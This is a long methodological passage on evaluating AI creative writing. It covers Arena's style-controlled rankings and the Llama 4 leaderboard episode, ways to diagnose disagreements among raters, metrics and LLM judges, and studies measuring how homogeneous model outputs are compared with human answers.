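Arena still uses a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for style, but its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that the correction doesn't suit every task. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without the style terms, after noticing that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. In May 2026, it began counting votes from conversations in which a user had been talking to one model before the site offered answers from two. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias.

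Arena's creative-writing ranking of 22 November 2026 is based on about 1.5 million votes for 425 models (Arena, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 1,525 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521, then Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, tied at 1,518. Anthropic and Google each have seven models in the top 15, and the remaining model is Meta's Muse Wonder, in 12th place.

The order matters less than it appears to. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 4-point lead should win about 50.6% of comparisons, and the 43 points between first and fifteenth place correspond to about 56%. The November list gives no margins of error, but Arena's March 2026 list does. Its leader had 1,487 points, plus or minus 18, from 1,144 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from first to eighth.

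The November list also doesn't indicate whether its scores are style-controlled. They probably are, since Arena described the search leaderboard's use of the ordinary model as an exception. Anyone citing the ranking as evidence of good prose should check. If they have their own votes, they can fit scores with and without style control using Arena's released code, *Arena-Rank*.

### Llama 4 and tuning for votes

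Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1,417 on LM Arena, enough for second place, but attributed it to "an experimental chat version" that the public couldn't download. LM Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LM Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd when LM Arena tested it.

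Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. Despite its title, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised models and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". But the episode is good evidence that votes can shape what developers build. In Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that would rank near the top. He added that optimising too much for such benchmarks had led the company astray, because it didn't produce the product people used most. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in playing down a leaderboard on which the released model did badly, but his admission about tuning didn't make Meta look good.

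Style control accounted for only a little of this. With the correction on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, still 27 places above the standard one. Small differences in score can separate many ranks, so the gap in quality may be smaller than it sounds. Even so, the tuning evidently did more than add length, headings, lists and bold type. It may have improved the content, or changed the tone and wording in ways that the four terms don't measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that the model dropped further when they also controlled for tone and emojis, though emojis had almost no effect on votes in their fit.

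Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena removes a model if the released version differs from the one tested. Developers may still test several variants privately and release whichever does best. The top variant's score is usually due partly to luck, so Arena labels it preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes correct for luck but not for any advantage gained by tuning a model to voters' tastes.

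### When style is part of what is judged

Style control treats length and formatting as confounders, outside influences that distort a comparison. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. If someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell, "9 November 1989" is a complete answer. A voter might prefer five paragraphs with headings, but an evaluator who wants to compare the models' knowledge has good reason to discount that preference.

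In a letter of condolence, however, length, layout and warmth are part of the quality of the writing. Suppose a model puts headings in such a letter and rightly loses votes for it. If the weight on headings comes from chat in general, where headings slightly help, the correction lowers the model's score further by subtracting an advantage the headings never gave it. If the weight comes only from letters, where headings hurt, the correction removes a penalty the model deserved.

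Length causes a similar problem in fiction. A longer story may be padded, or it may develop its characters more fully. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may rise together for reasons its regression doesn't account for, in which case controlling for length also removes some of the effect of quality. Controlling for tone is even harder to justify, because some requests call for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me".

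An evaluator of prose can fairly control for anything that isn't part of the text, such as its position on the screen or the company behind it, and for formatting that the eventual readers won't see, such as bold type in a speech. The evaluator can also control for length if the assignment fixes it, but length has to count when the writer had to decide how much to say. Tone, word choice, rhythm and paragraphing have to count too. How headings and lists should count depends on the text's purpose. They belong in the assessment of a user manual, where they help readers find things, but in a short story they are usually a fault that raters should be free to penalize.

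### Matching the texts before the vote

It is better to remove differences in length or formatting before anyone votes, when this can be done fairly. The evaluator asks both models for, say, 400 words of continuous prose, displays both responses as plain text, and uses only pairs whose lengths are within 10% of each other. This is stricter than LitBench's method, which balanced length across the whole set of pairs but not within each pair. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model is then enough to analyze the votes.

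A statistical correction has to assume how the effect of length grows and, in Arena's case, that the effect is the same for every pair of models. It also has to estimate how voters would have chosen between texts they never saw. With matched pairs, voters read the actual texts, and a model gains nothing by padding its answers or cutting them short. Matched pairs also work with a few hundred votes, whereas a regression with several extra terms would give very uncertain weights with so few.

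The evaluator has to match lengths when the models write their answers, though. If model A normally writes 800 words and the evaluator keeps only its answers near 400, the sample won't represent A's usual writing. Having a model shorten the long answers afterwards may also change their tone or apparent expertise. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that prompting for one feature of style changes others as well.

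An evaluator can measure how much formatting itself sways raters by showing a randomly chosen half of them a text with headings and the rest the same text without headings. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials like this because its own analysis was observational.

Matched pairs can't show whether a model chooses a sensible length when nobody specifies one. To test that, the evaluator also needs comparisons in which each model writes as it normally would, judged by people who have time to read both texts in full. If a model wins these comparisons but only ties when the lengths match, the raters' written reasons may show whether they valued the extra material or were just impressed by its length.

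## Finding out why two measures disagree

An evaluator who collects human ratings, style metrics and an LLM judge's scores for the same texts will often get three different rankings. A low correlation between two of them doesn't show which one is wrong, or that either is. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), which is about chatbots, gives two possible reasons. The human ratings may be unreliable, or the metric and the raters may be measuring different aspects of quality. With prose, the texts may also be too close in quality for any measure to rank them, or they may have a fault that a reader notices only after reading many texts. Noise is best checked first, because it is the easiest cause to measure and can look like the others.

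### Rater noise

When only a few people rate each text, part of the average is luck, and no metric can predict luck. This limits how well even a perfect metric can appear to do, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out. For a metric that always gives the same text the same score, the limit follows from the reliability R of the panel's average:

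observed correlation = true correlation × sqrt(R)

To estimate R, the evaluator can randomly split each text's raters into two halves, correlate the halves' average ratings, and apply the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single raters had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55. The average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.74 to 0.78, so a perfect metric would have correlated with that average at no more than about 0.88.

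One sign of noise is that a judge matches people better on questions where people agree with each other. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this pattern, with correlations above 0.4 for completeness and helpfulness, two of the qualities human raters agreed on most. The direct test is to have more people rate the same texts. If noise is the cause, the correlation will rise roughly as the formula predicts.

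Tutone and colleagues, whose LLM judge gave every machine story full marks for creativity, also tested seven style metrics. Their results show what noise can and can't explain. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the machine stories, which were meant to be 200 to 500 words long. The raters were 115 volunteers, ranging from professors to people with no academic connection, who scored the machine and human stories on creativity and ten related qualities.

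Nearly all the correlations between the metrics and the human ratings were between -0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, the n-gram metric mentioned earlier, correlated with rated creativity at 0.07 and with each of the other ten qualities at 0.11 or less. Perplexity correlated with effectiveness at -0.23, so people slightly preferred predictable stories. The highest correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and elaboration (richness of detail).

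The human ratings were noisy. The volunteers completed only 441 evaluations, an average of 2.21 per story. If two individual raters' scores correlated at 0.2, the averages would have a reliability of about 0.36, and even a perfect metric would correlate with them at only about 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 to correct for this raises the 0.29 to nearly 0.5, so noise may be hiding a useful relationship in that case. But it raises the Creativity Index's 0.07 only to 0.12, and noise can't explain why perplexity's correlation was negative.

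Translation may also help explain why people rated the human and model stories so similarly. The volunteers could read every story in Italian, the first language of 91% of them. Each model translated its own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones, so anyone who read a human story in Italian was rating a machine's wording.

### Different ideas of quality

Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. The sign is that raters within each group agree with each other, but the groups rank the texts differently. Averaging all the ratings together can hide this split completely.

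For *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. In a pilot study, 60 people read pairs of stories without knowing who had written them and chose the kitschier one. The machine story got 50.7% of the votes, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

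But the participants had also defined kitsch in their own words. Those who took it to mean sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing chose the machine story 68% of the time, while those who took it to mean bad art chose it 31% of the time. In the main study, with 101 participants, those figures were 85% and 32%. Asking for a definition revealed this disagreement, which more raters would never have resolved. An evaluator who tries this should collect the definitions before the votes, so that raters can't adjust their definitions to fit their choices.

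Another test is to give two groups the same texts and check whether they differ in how strongly they prefer human or machine writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this in their larger experiment. Both groups preferred the machine's writing after fine-tuning, but they still differed. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a 70% chance that general readers would prefer the machine's text and a 58% chance that trained readers would, a difference far too large to be luck.

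The groups can even prefer opposite things. For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 models for stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", but avoid the obvious plot. They used four sets of words and kept 431 stories after removing one participant and any stories that were much too short or too long.

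Most of the automatic measures favoured the human stories, which scored higher for novelty, surprise and variety. The machine stories were longer and had more complex sentences. Human and LLM judges then rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5:

| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

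The experts broadly agreed with the automatic measures, while the lay raters and LLM judges preferred the machine stories. This reversal suggests that the groups were judging by different standards. Noise doesn't explain it, because both human groups had clear preferences of more than a point. A narrow range of texts doesn't explain it either, because that can shrink a correlation towards zero but doesn't normally reverse it.

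Ismayilzada and colleagues tried to identify those standards by predicting each group's ratings from the automatic measures. The experts rated stories higher when they differed in meaning from others written for the same three words (a coefficient of 0.56). Lay raters and LLM judges rated such stories lower (-0.32 and -0.58) and rated stories with more distinct words higher (0.37 and 0.42). The number of distinct words had almost no effect on the experts' ratings.

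This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The regression combined human and machine stories, which differed in both features, so a judge who preferred human stories for some unrelated reason, such as humour, would appear to value distinctiveness. Analysing the human and machine stories separately would be a better test. The match between the experts' ratings and the metrics is also weaker than it sounds, since the novelty score didn't predict those ratings at all.

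The experts may also have marked stories down for being machine-written. They guessed each story's source correctly 94% of the time. But the lay raters were right 81% of the time and still preferred the machine stories, so recognising a machine's style doesn't always lead to disliking it. The experts were graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, so they may not represent professional writers or editors.

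### Too narrow a range of texts

A metric that easily separates a good story from a terrible one may seem useless on a set of stories that are all fairly good. Part of that failure is arithmetic. If r is the original correlation and u is the new spread of human ratings divided by the old one (both measured as standard deviations), the correlation in the narrower set is:

new correlation = r × u / sqrt(1 - r² + r² × u²)

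Suppose a metric correlates with human ratings at 0.6, and the evaluator removes the best and worst texts until the spread of ratings is half what it was. The range-restriction formula gives a new correlation of 0.3/sqrt(0.73), or about 0.35, though the metric is as accurate as before.

If a metric's correlation with rated quality is 0.6, differences in quality account for 0.36 of the variance in its scores, and everything else accounts for 0.64. Halving the spread of quality reduces the 0.36 to a quarter, 0.09, but leaves the 0.64 unchanged. Quality then accounts for 0.09 out of 0.73, or 12%, and the correlation falls to the square root of 0.12, about 0.35. This assumes that the metric's scores rise linearly with quality and that its typical error is the same at every level of quality.

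Research on summarization and formality transfer has found the same problem. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied ROUGE, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When they compared only systems whose scores were as close as those in typical research, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was near 0. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) also found lower correlations among only the few best or few worst systems.

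Choosing responses with a wider range of scores makes a judge look better. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 responses chosen to include low, middle and high scores from LLM judges. The paper warns that this selection inflates the agreement between the judges and people.

A ceiling on the scale can also narrow the range of scores. Tutone and colleagues' human raters gave the machine stories about as wide a range of scores as the human-written ones, but the LLM judge's creativity scores were identical, so no correlation could be calculated.

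### Testing the inference with 25 ratings per item

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually detailed human ratings of responses to 50 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as one for a short advertisement. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of responses. In total, 2,296 people provided 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. They judged how well a response met the user's goal, which is broader than the quality of its prose.

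With 25 ratings per response, rater noise is a minor problem. Even if two raters' scores correlate at only 0.2, the average ratings have a reliability of about 0.86, so a perfect metric could reach a correlation of 0.93 with them. Across all 750 responses, the average correlation with human ratings was only 0.36 for scores based on perplexity, 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for LLM judges.

The correlations were lower still among responses that people had rated similarly. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of the automated scores when several responses are about equally good, but selecting similar responses also narrows the range of ratings, which lowers the correlation by itself. The formula can estimate how large this effect is. If the average ratings follow a normal curve, the most similar 80%, 60% and 40% of responses have about 66%, 46% and 30% of the original spread.

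| Automated score | All responses | Most similar 80%: predicted, actual | Most similar 60%: predicted, actual | Most similar 40%: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.18, 0.24 | 0.11, 0.15 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.16, 0.18 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| LLM judges | 0.31 | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.09, 0.12 |

The narrower range therefore explains most or all of the drop. Reward models and LLM judges did a little worse than predicted on the 80% set, perhaps because the discarded responses included more very bad ones than there would be in a normal distribution. The prediction is approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations and the researchers used rank correlations.

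People would have trouble with this test too. By the same formula, a second panel of 25 people would correlate with the first at about 0.86 on the full set but only about 0.45 on the most similar 40%.

Jiang and colleagues also selected the most similar responses separately for each request. This lowered the correlations much less, to 0.34 for perplexity, 0.30 for reward models and 0.23 for LLM judges among the most similar 40%. But this method keeps the differences between requests. If the advertisements tend to get higher scores than the poems from both people and automated measures, the correlation can stay fairly high even if the automated scores don't separate good advertisements from better ones.

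To show that a metric loses accuracy beyond the effect of range, an evaluator should measure the actual spread of ratings in the narrower set, instead of assuming a normal curve, and check whether the correlation is clearly below the formula's prediction. The evaluator can also compare the slope across all texts with the slope among similar texts. If a one-point rise in human ratings goes with a half-point rise in the metric across all texts, it should still do so among similar texts when only the range has changed. A flatter slope, or larger errors around it, would show that the metric is less accurate there.

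Jiang and colleagues were mainly concerned that reward models give very different scores to responses that people consider equally good. A correlation is a poor test of this, because it measures whether two rankings match, and equally good responses have no correct ranking. A better test would compare how much a reward model's scores vary overall with how much they vary among responses with nearly equal human ratings.

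The automated scores also tended to match people less well on the responses that the 25 raters disagreed about most. Part of the reason is again the narrow range of average ratings. A response that averages 4.8 out of 5 can't be very contested, so the most contested responses have similar averages, closer to 3. Those averages are also noisier.

The contested sets were small, and the results depended on how the researchers measured disagreement. For the 120 most contested responses, the reward models' correlation was 0.29 with one measure of disagreement and 0.36 with another, compared with 0.33 on the full set. For the 30 most contested, it was between -0.07 and 0.38. With only 30 responses, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.3. Perplexity's correlation dropped more, and more consistently, but the drop is hard to interpret without knowing the range of average ratings in each set.

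An evaluator choosing between two good models needs a measure that works on similar texts, so a correlation of 0.1 is little help whatever its cause. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the correlation is low because the texts span a narrow range of quality, the evaluator needs many more texts or a more precise measure, but a metric that fails only on good writing needs replacing.

### Faults that show only across many texts

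The experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study differed from the lay raters in how many stories they read, as well as in training. Each expert read all 431 stories. The lay raters judged only 273 of them, with five ratings per story, so each read about 14 on average. The experts therefore knew things about the stories that a lay rater couldn't learn from reading so few.

One of those things is how often the models repeat themselves. "In the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories and "in the heart of a" 20 times, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared only twice each. A lay rater might have read "in the heart of" once or twice without minding, but the experts read it dozens of times. So some of their preference for distinctive stories may come from fatigue rather than a different standard, and the study can't separate the two.

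A familiar phrase like "In the heart of a bustling city" can please a reader the first time because it is easy to take in and sets a scene instantly. Klinge and colleagues describe the hedonic fluency model, a psychological theory that people like things more when they can process them more quickly. But this theory alone would predict that the phrase becomes more pleasing each time, since it keeps getting easier to process.

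The phrase probably becomes tiresome because it stops being informative. In a single story, it seems to have been chosen for that story. After it has opened ten stories about different places, the reader can predict it, learns nothing from it about this particular city, and suspects the writer would have used it whatever the story was about. None of these studies measured this change directly, but it would explain why people who use a model every day complain about phrases that win votes from people who see them once.

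A vote on a single pair can't show how a reader's reaction to a phrase changes with repetition, because the vote depends only on the two texts and what the rater has already read. Suppose a phrase adds 0.3 to a text's Bradley-Terry score the first time a reader sees it, but each earlier encounter reduces that effect by 0.1. Against an otherwise equal text, the text with the phrase wins 57% of votes from new readers. At the fourth encounter the phrase makes no difference, and by the tenth the text with it wins only 35%. The phrase does more harm than good over the ten encounters, but a test that shows each new reader only one pair will still give a 57% win rate.

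If raters compare two models that both overuse a phrase, the phrase changes both scores by the same amount, and the gap between them stays the same. Different models often converge on similar wording, so a leaderboard built from these comparisons could show steady progress while every model on it repeats the same phrase.

LLM judges also miss phrases repeated across texts when they are given one text at a time. Tutone and colleagues started a new prompt for every story and every quality. This was a sensible way to stop one score from influencing the next, but it also prevented the judge from detecting that a phrase had appeared in 20 other stories.

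The easiest test uses data that most evaluators already have. If each rater reads the texts in a random order, the evaluator can check whether ratings for a model fall as the rater reads more of its work. The evaluator can then use the ratings for human texts in the same sequence to tell how much of the fall is ordinary tiredness. Ismayilzada and colleagues' experts could have provided this evidence if each had read the stories in a different random order.

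A more direct test is to have raters compare sets of texts. The evaluator gives each rater ten texts by one model and ten by another, all written for different prompts, and asks which set they would rather keep reading. If one model wins most single pairs but loses when raters compare sets, it probably repeats itself from text to text. The test takes about ten times as much reading per vote, so it makes sense only for the few models that do best in single pairs.

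### From the pattern to the next test

More than one cause can apply at once, so an evaluator may need to run several of these tests.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of the same panel rank the texts differently | Rater noise | Add raters to the same texts and see whether the correlation rises as predicted |
| Each group agrees internally, but the groups' rankings differ or reverse | Different ideas of quality | Ask raters to define their standard, then give both groups the same texts and a narrower question |
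| Two measures agree on mixed texts but not on similar ones | Narrow range | Compare the drop with the formula's prediction and check whether the slope has changed |
| A judge gives nearly every text the top score | Narrow range, caused by the scale | Make the judge choose between pairs, in both orders |
| A model wins single comparisons, but regular readers complain about its writing | A fault that shows only across many texts | Track ratings by reading order, then have raters compare sets |

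## Measuring how alike outputs are, within and across models

A reader who has seen "In the heart of a bustling city" ten times knows that a model can repeat itself. To show that it does so more than another model or more than people do, an evaluator needs to measure homogeneity, meaning how alike outputs are relative to a stated comparison. The comparison matters as much as the measure because a high similarity score doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. If fifty people each wrote a metaphor about time, some of them would repeat each other too.

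### Idea, wording and form

Two texts can be alike in their ideas, their wording or their form. "Time is a river that carries us all" and "The hours flow past like a stream" express much the same idea in different words. "Time is a thief that steals our youth" has the same sentence pattern as the first example and shares half its words, but expresses a different idea.

Wording is the easiest to measure, because a program can count the words or sequences of characters that two texts share. Form includes length, layout and sentence patterns, which a program can also count. Ideas are harder to measure, because a person or a language model has to read the texts and decide which ones make the same point. The result depends on how finely they divide the ideas, since a river and a stream could count as one idea or two.

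Differences in length and formatting can distort a measure of how similar models' content is. In a pilot described in Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026), an automated similarity measure ranked Ernie 4.5 as the model whose content differed most from the others'. On inspection, its answers were unusual mainly in their length and formatting. When Parikh allowed only one-word answers, Ernie was more conventional than most models and never gave an answer that no other model gave.

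### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the effective number of ideas

Most studies of homogeneity use text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model produces from a text, and developers train the model so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. If we think of each list as an arrow in space, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

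cosine(a, b) = (a1 × b1 + a2 × b2 + ...) / (length of a × length of b)

An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Two arrows score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and few of them have a clear meaning, but three are enough to show how a shared prompt can raise similarity. Suppose the first number measures how much a text is a metaphor about time, the second how much it is about rivers, and the third how much it is about thieves. A river metaphor might be (3, 2, 0) and a thief metaphor (3, 0, 2). Their similarity is 9/13, or 0.69. A sentence about rivers from a geography book might be (0, 2, 0), and its similarity to the river metaphor is only 0.55. The two metaphors score as more alike than the two texts about rivers because they answer the same prompt.

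Researchers can avoid this problem by labelling the idea in each response and counting the labels. A simple count of different ideas gives a rare idea as much weight as a common one, so they often calculate the effective number of ideas instead. If p is the share of responses that use an idea, the Shannon entropy H and the effective number are:

H = -(p1 × ln(p1) + p2 × ln(p2) + ...)

effective number = exp(H)

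If all the ideas are equally common, the effective number equals the number of ideas. Suppose that eight of ten responses compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver. H is then 0.64, and the effective number is 1.9. If five responses used the river and five the weaver, the effective number would be 2.0. The two effective numbers are almost the same, although one idea dominates only in the first set, so an evaluator should also report the share of the most common idea.

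The effective number also depends on the sample size. Three answers can't contain more than three ideas, so comparing three people's answers with 50 from a model would be unfair. Average similarity between pairs doesn't have this bias, though it is less precise in a small sample.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues, whose 25 ratings per response were useful for studying disagreement, also produced the best-known results on homogeneity. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to GPT-4 and chose 100 for this part of the study. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness. The researchers then embedded the responses and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs.

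In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's responses to one prompt was above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, averaged 0.81.

Both of those models also used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues called the overall pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that it could make human thought more uniform as people repeatedly read similar outputs.

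To show that 0.8 was high, they compared it with the similarity of randomly paired responses to different prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this baseline is far too low. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, much of their vocabulary and usually a format, whoever writes them. Responses to different prompts, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an essay on what would happen if the air had more oxygen, have almost nothing in common.

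### How similar different ideas already are

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, using responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had given them. Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses to each of 15 prompts and labelled the main idea in each response. Pairs with different labels had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% were above 0.8. For all 50 prompts in the set, the researchers also clustered the embeddings and compared responses from different clusters. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% were above 0.8.

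A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two responses share an idea. The least similar pairs of models averaged 0.71, which is about the similarity of two responses with different ideas.

The useful part of the scale is narrow. Suppose pairs of responses with the same idea have an average similarity of 0.85, and pairs with different ideas average 0.70. If eight responses in ten use the river and the other two each use a different metaphor, two randomly chosen responses will share an idea about 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). The average similarity is then 0.66 × 0.85 + 0.34 × 0.70, or 0.80. With ten equally common ideas, it would be about 0.72. In this example, a difference of only 0.08 separates a very repetitive set of responses from a varied one.

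The critique does not refute all of the original finding. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, comparing 61.2% from Jiang and colleagues with their own 20% and 32%. That ratio is rough because the 61.2% comes from a test with a different sampling method. It also seems to be the share of prompts whose average similarity was above 0.8, not the share of individual pairs.

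The stricter comparison may be too strict. All the responses came from models, so if models share a style that people don't, that style also makes responses with different ideas more similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to unrelated prompts were hardly more alike when they came from the same model than when they came from different models (0.111 against 0.109). This shows that a model's own habits add little similarity when the topics differ, but detecting a style common to all the models would require human answers to the same prompts.

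### One river and many small streams

In the original paper, Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models and reported that they "form just two primary clusters", one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

Drawing such a picture requires reducing each embedding to two numbers, which discards most of the information. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics, two numbers captured only 25 to 41% of the variation. They tried several clustering methods and found more than two groups for every topic, although the number of groups depended on the method. The topic in the original example, time, was also among the least varied of the 12, which favoured the original claim.

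Labelling the metaphors avoids embeddings altogether. Claude Fable 5 labelled both the new responses and the 43-model set from the original authors:

| Time compared to | 750 new responses | 2,150 original responses |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns include responses that offer several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The weaver ranked third or lower in both sets, and many rarer metaphors appeared, from glaciers to candles, so the two-cluster description is wrong. But the concentration that worried Jiang and colleagues is real, and it was stronger in their data than in the critics'.

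The effective number of metaphors in the new responses was 6.2, but 132 of the 750 responses listed several metaphors for the user to choose from, and most of these came from five models. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9, and the river's share was 85.1%. How varied the models seem therefore depends partly on whether a list of options counts as variety. It may count for a user who wants ideas, but a reader of the finished text will see only one of the listed metaphors.

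Jiang and colleagues also concluded that solutions were needed "at the model training level", because responses stayed very similar even with a sampling method designed to make them more varied. The failure of one sampling method doesn't show that the solution has to come from training, and Schaeffer and colleagues raised measured diversity just by rewording the prompt.

### Why the comparison needs people

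Neither the original paper nor the critique shows how varied people's answers to the same prompts would be. This matters for the river metaphor because people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. If 80% of people would also choose it, the models are imitating human habits accurately, but if only 20% would, the models have made a common metaphor much more common.

Researchers can collect answers from people for comparison, but it is hard to be sure that people wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but decided not to use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. This problem is more serious when measuring how alike outputs are than when studying preferences. If half of a supposedly human sample comes from ChatGPT, it will make people look about as repetitive as models.

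The number of answers needed is another obstacle. Matching what Jiang and colleagues collected from a single model would take 50 human answers to each of 100 prompts, or 5,000 in all. The 50 answers to each prompt should come from different people, because a person who answers the same question again remembers their earlier answers, so the new ones aren't independent.

Model outputs can therefore be compared with human writing in two ways. Comparing different models with different people shows whether models as a group are less varied than people as a group. Comparing repeated answers from one model with answers from different people shows what may happen when many users who would once have written their own text rely on the same assistant. Models could easily be as varied as people in the first comparison even if each model's own answers are less varied than people's in the second.

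### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh's census avoids embeddings and has a human baseline, though an old one. Parikh asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and, in a 96th prompt, just to name a word. Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants, then counted two answers as the same only if the words matched.

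The models' answers were very similar. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

The top answer averaged a 63% share. It would have averaged 12% if the models had picked from the same set of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, so they weren't simply choosing common words. Their less common answers were also alike. When a model didn't choose "ketchup" as a condiment, it chose "mustard" 91% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, 78% of answers to a request for an unusual fruit were "durian" or "rambutan".

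Parikh also scores each model by the average surprisal of its answers, given what the other models answered. One extra bit means the answers are half as likely on average. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least, at 5.30. A high score isn't necessarily good, because some of Phi-4's unusual answers were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to be more conventional than older ones. But across all six major providers, the trend was small enough to be chance once Parikh compared models of similar size.

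For the human baseline, Parikh used a study from about 2004 in which American undergraduates listed members of various categories, 20 of which are also in the census. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of the students' first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, only 31% of the students named an oak first.

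Those averages pool all eight answers from each model, but each student gave only one first answer. So Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

The two groups' tasks differed slightly, since the students wrote a list and the models gave a single answer. Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. "Diamond" made up 30% of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when Parikh used the students' wording, "a precious stone". Parikh used the students' wording wherever the two differed, but only with the 44 models from the earlier round. The 105 models aren't independent either, because 16 are versions of GPT. But the students also had a lot in common, and a wider sample of people would probably have given more varied answers. These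 problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

A bigger limitation is that the census measures variety in a model's choices but not in its prose. A model may name an oak every time and still describe it in many ways, or it may describe many different trees in the same way.

### Full answers in 13 languages

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared longer answers by models and people. The researchers took 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote both sides of conversations with an assistant. Most prompts had about three answers by different people. The researchers had 23 models with publicly available weights answer each prompt 50 times, and embedded everything with the model Jiang and colleagues had used.

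| Two answers to the same prompt | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

The fair comparison between groups is 0.750 with 0.657. The gap of 0.093 is substantial, since the useful part of this scale may be only about 0.15 wide. The 0.657 score also supports the view that shared prompts explain much of the similarity Jiang and colleagues found, because it compares different people's responses to these prompts and no model was involved.

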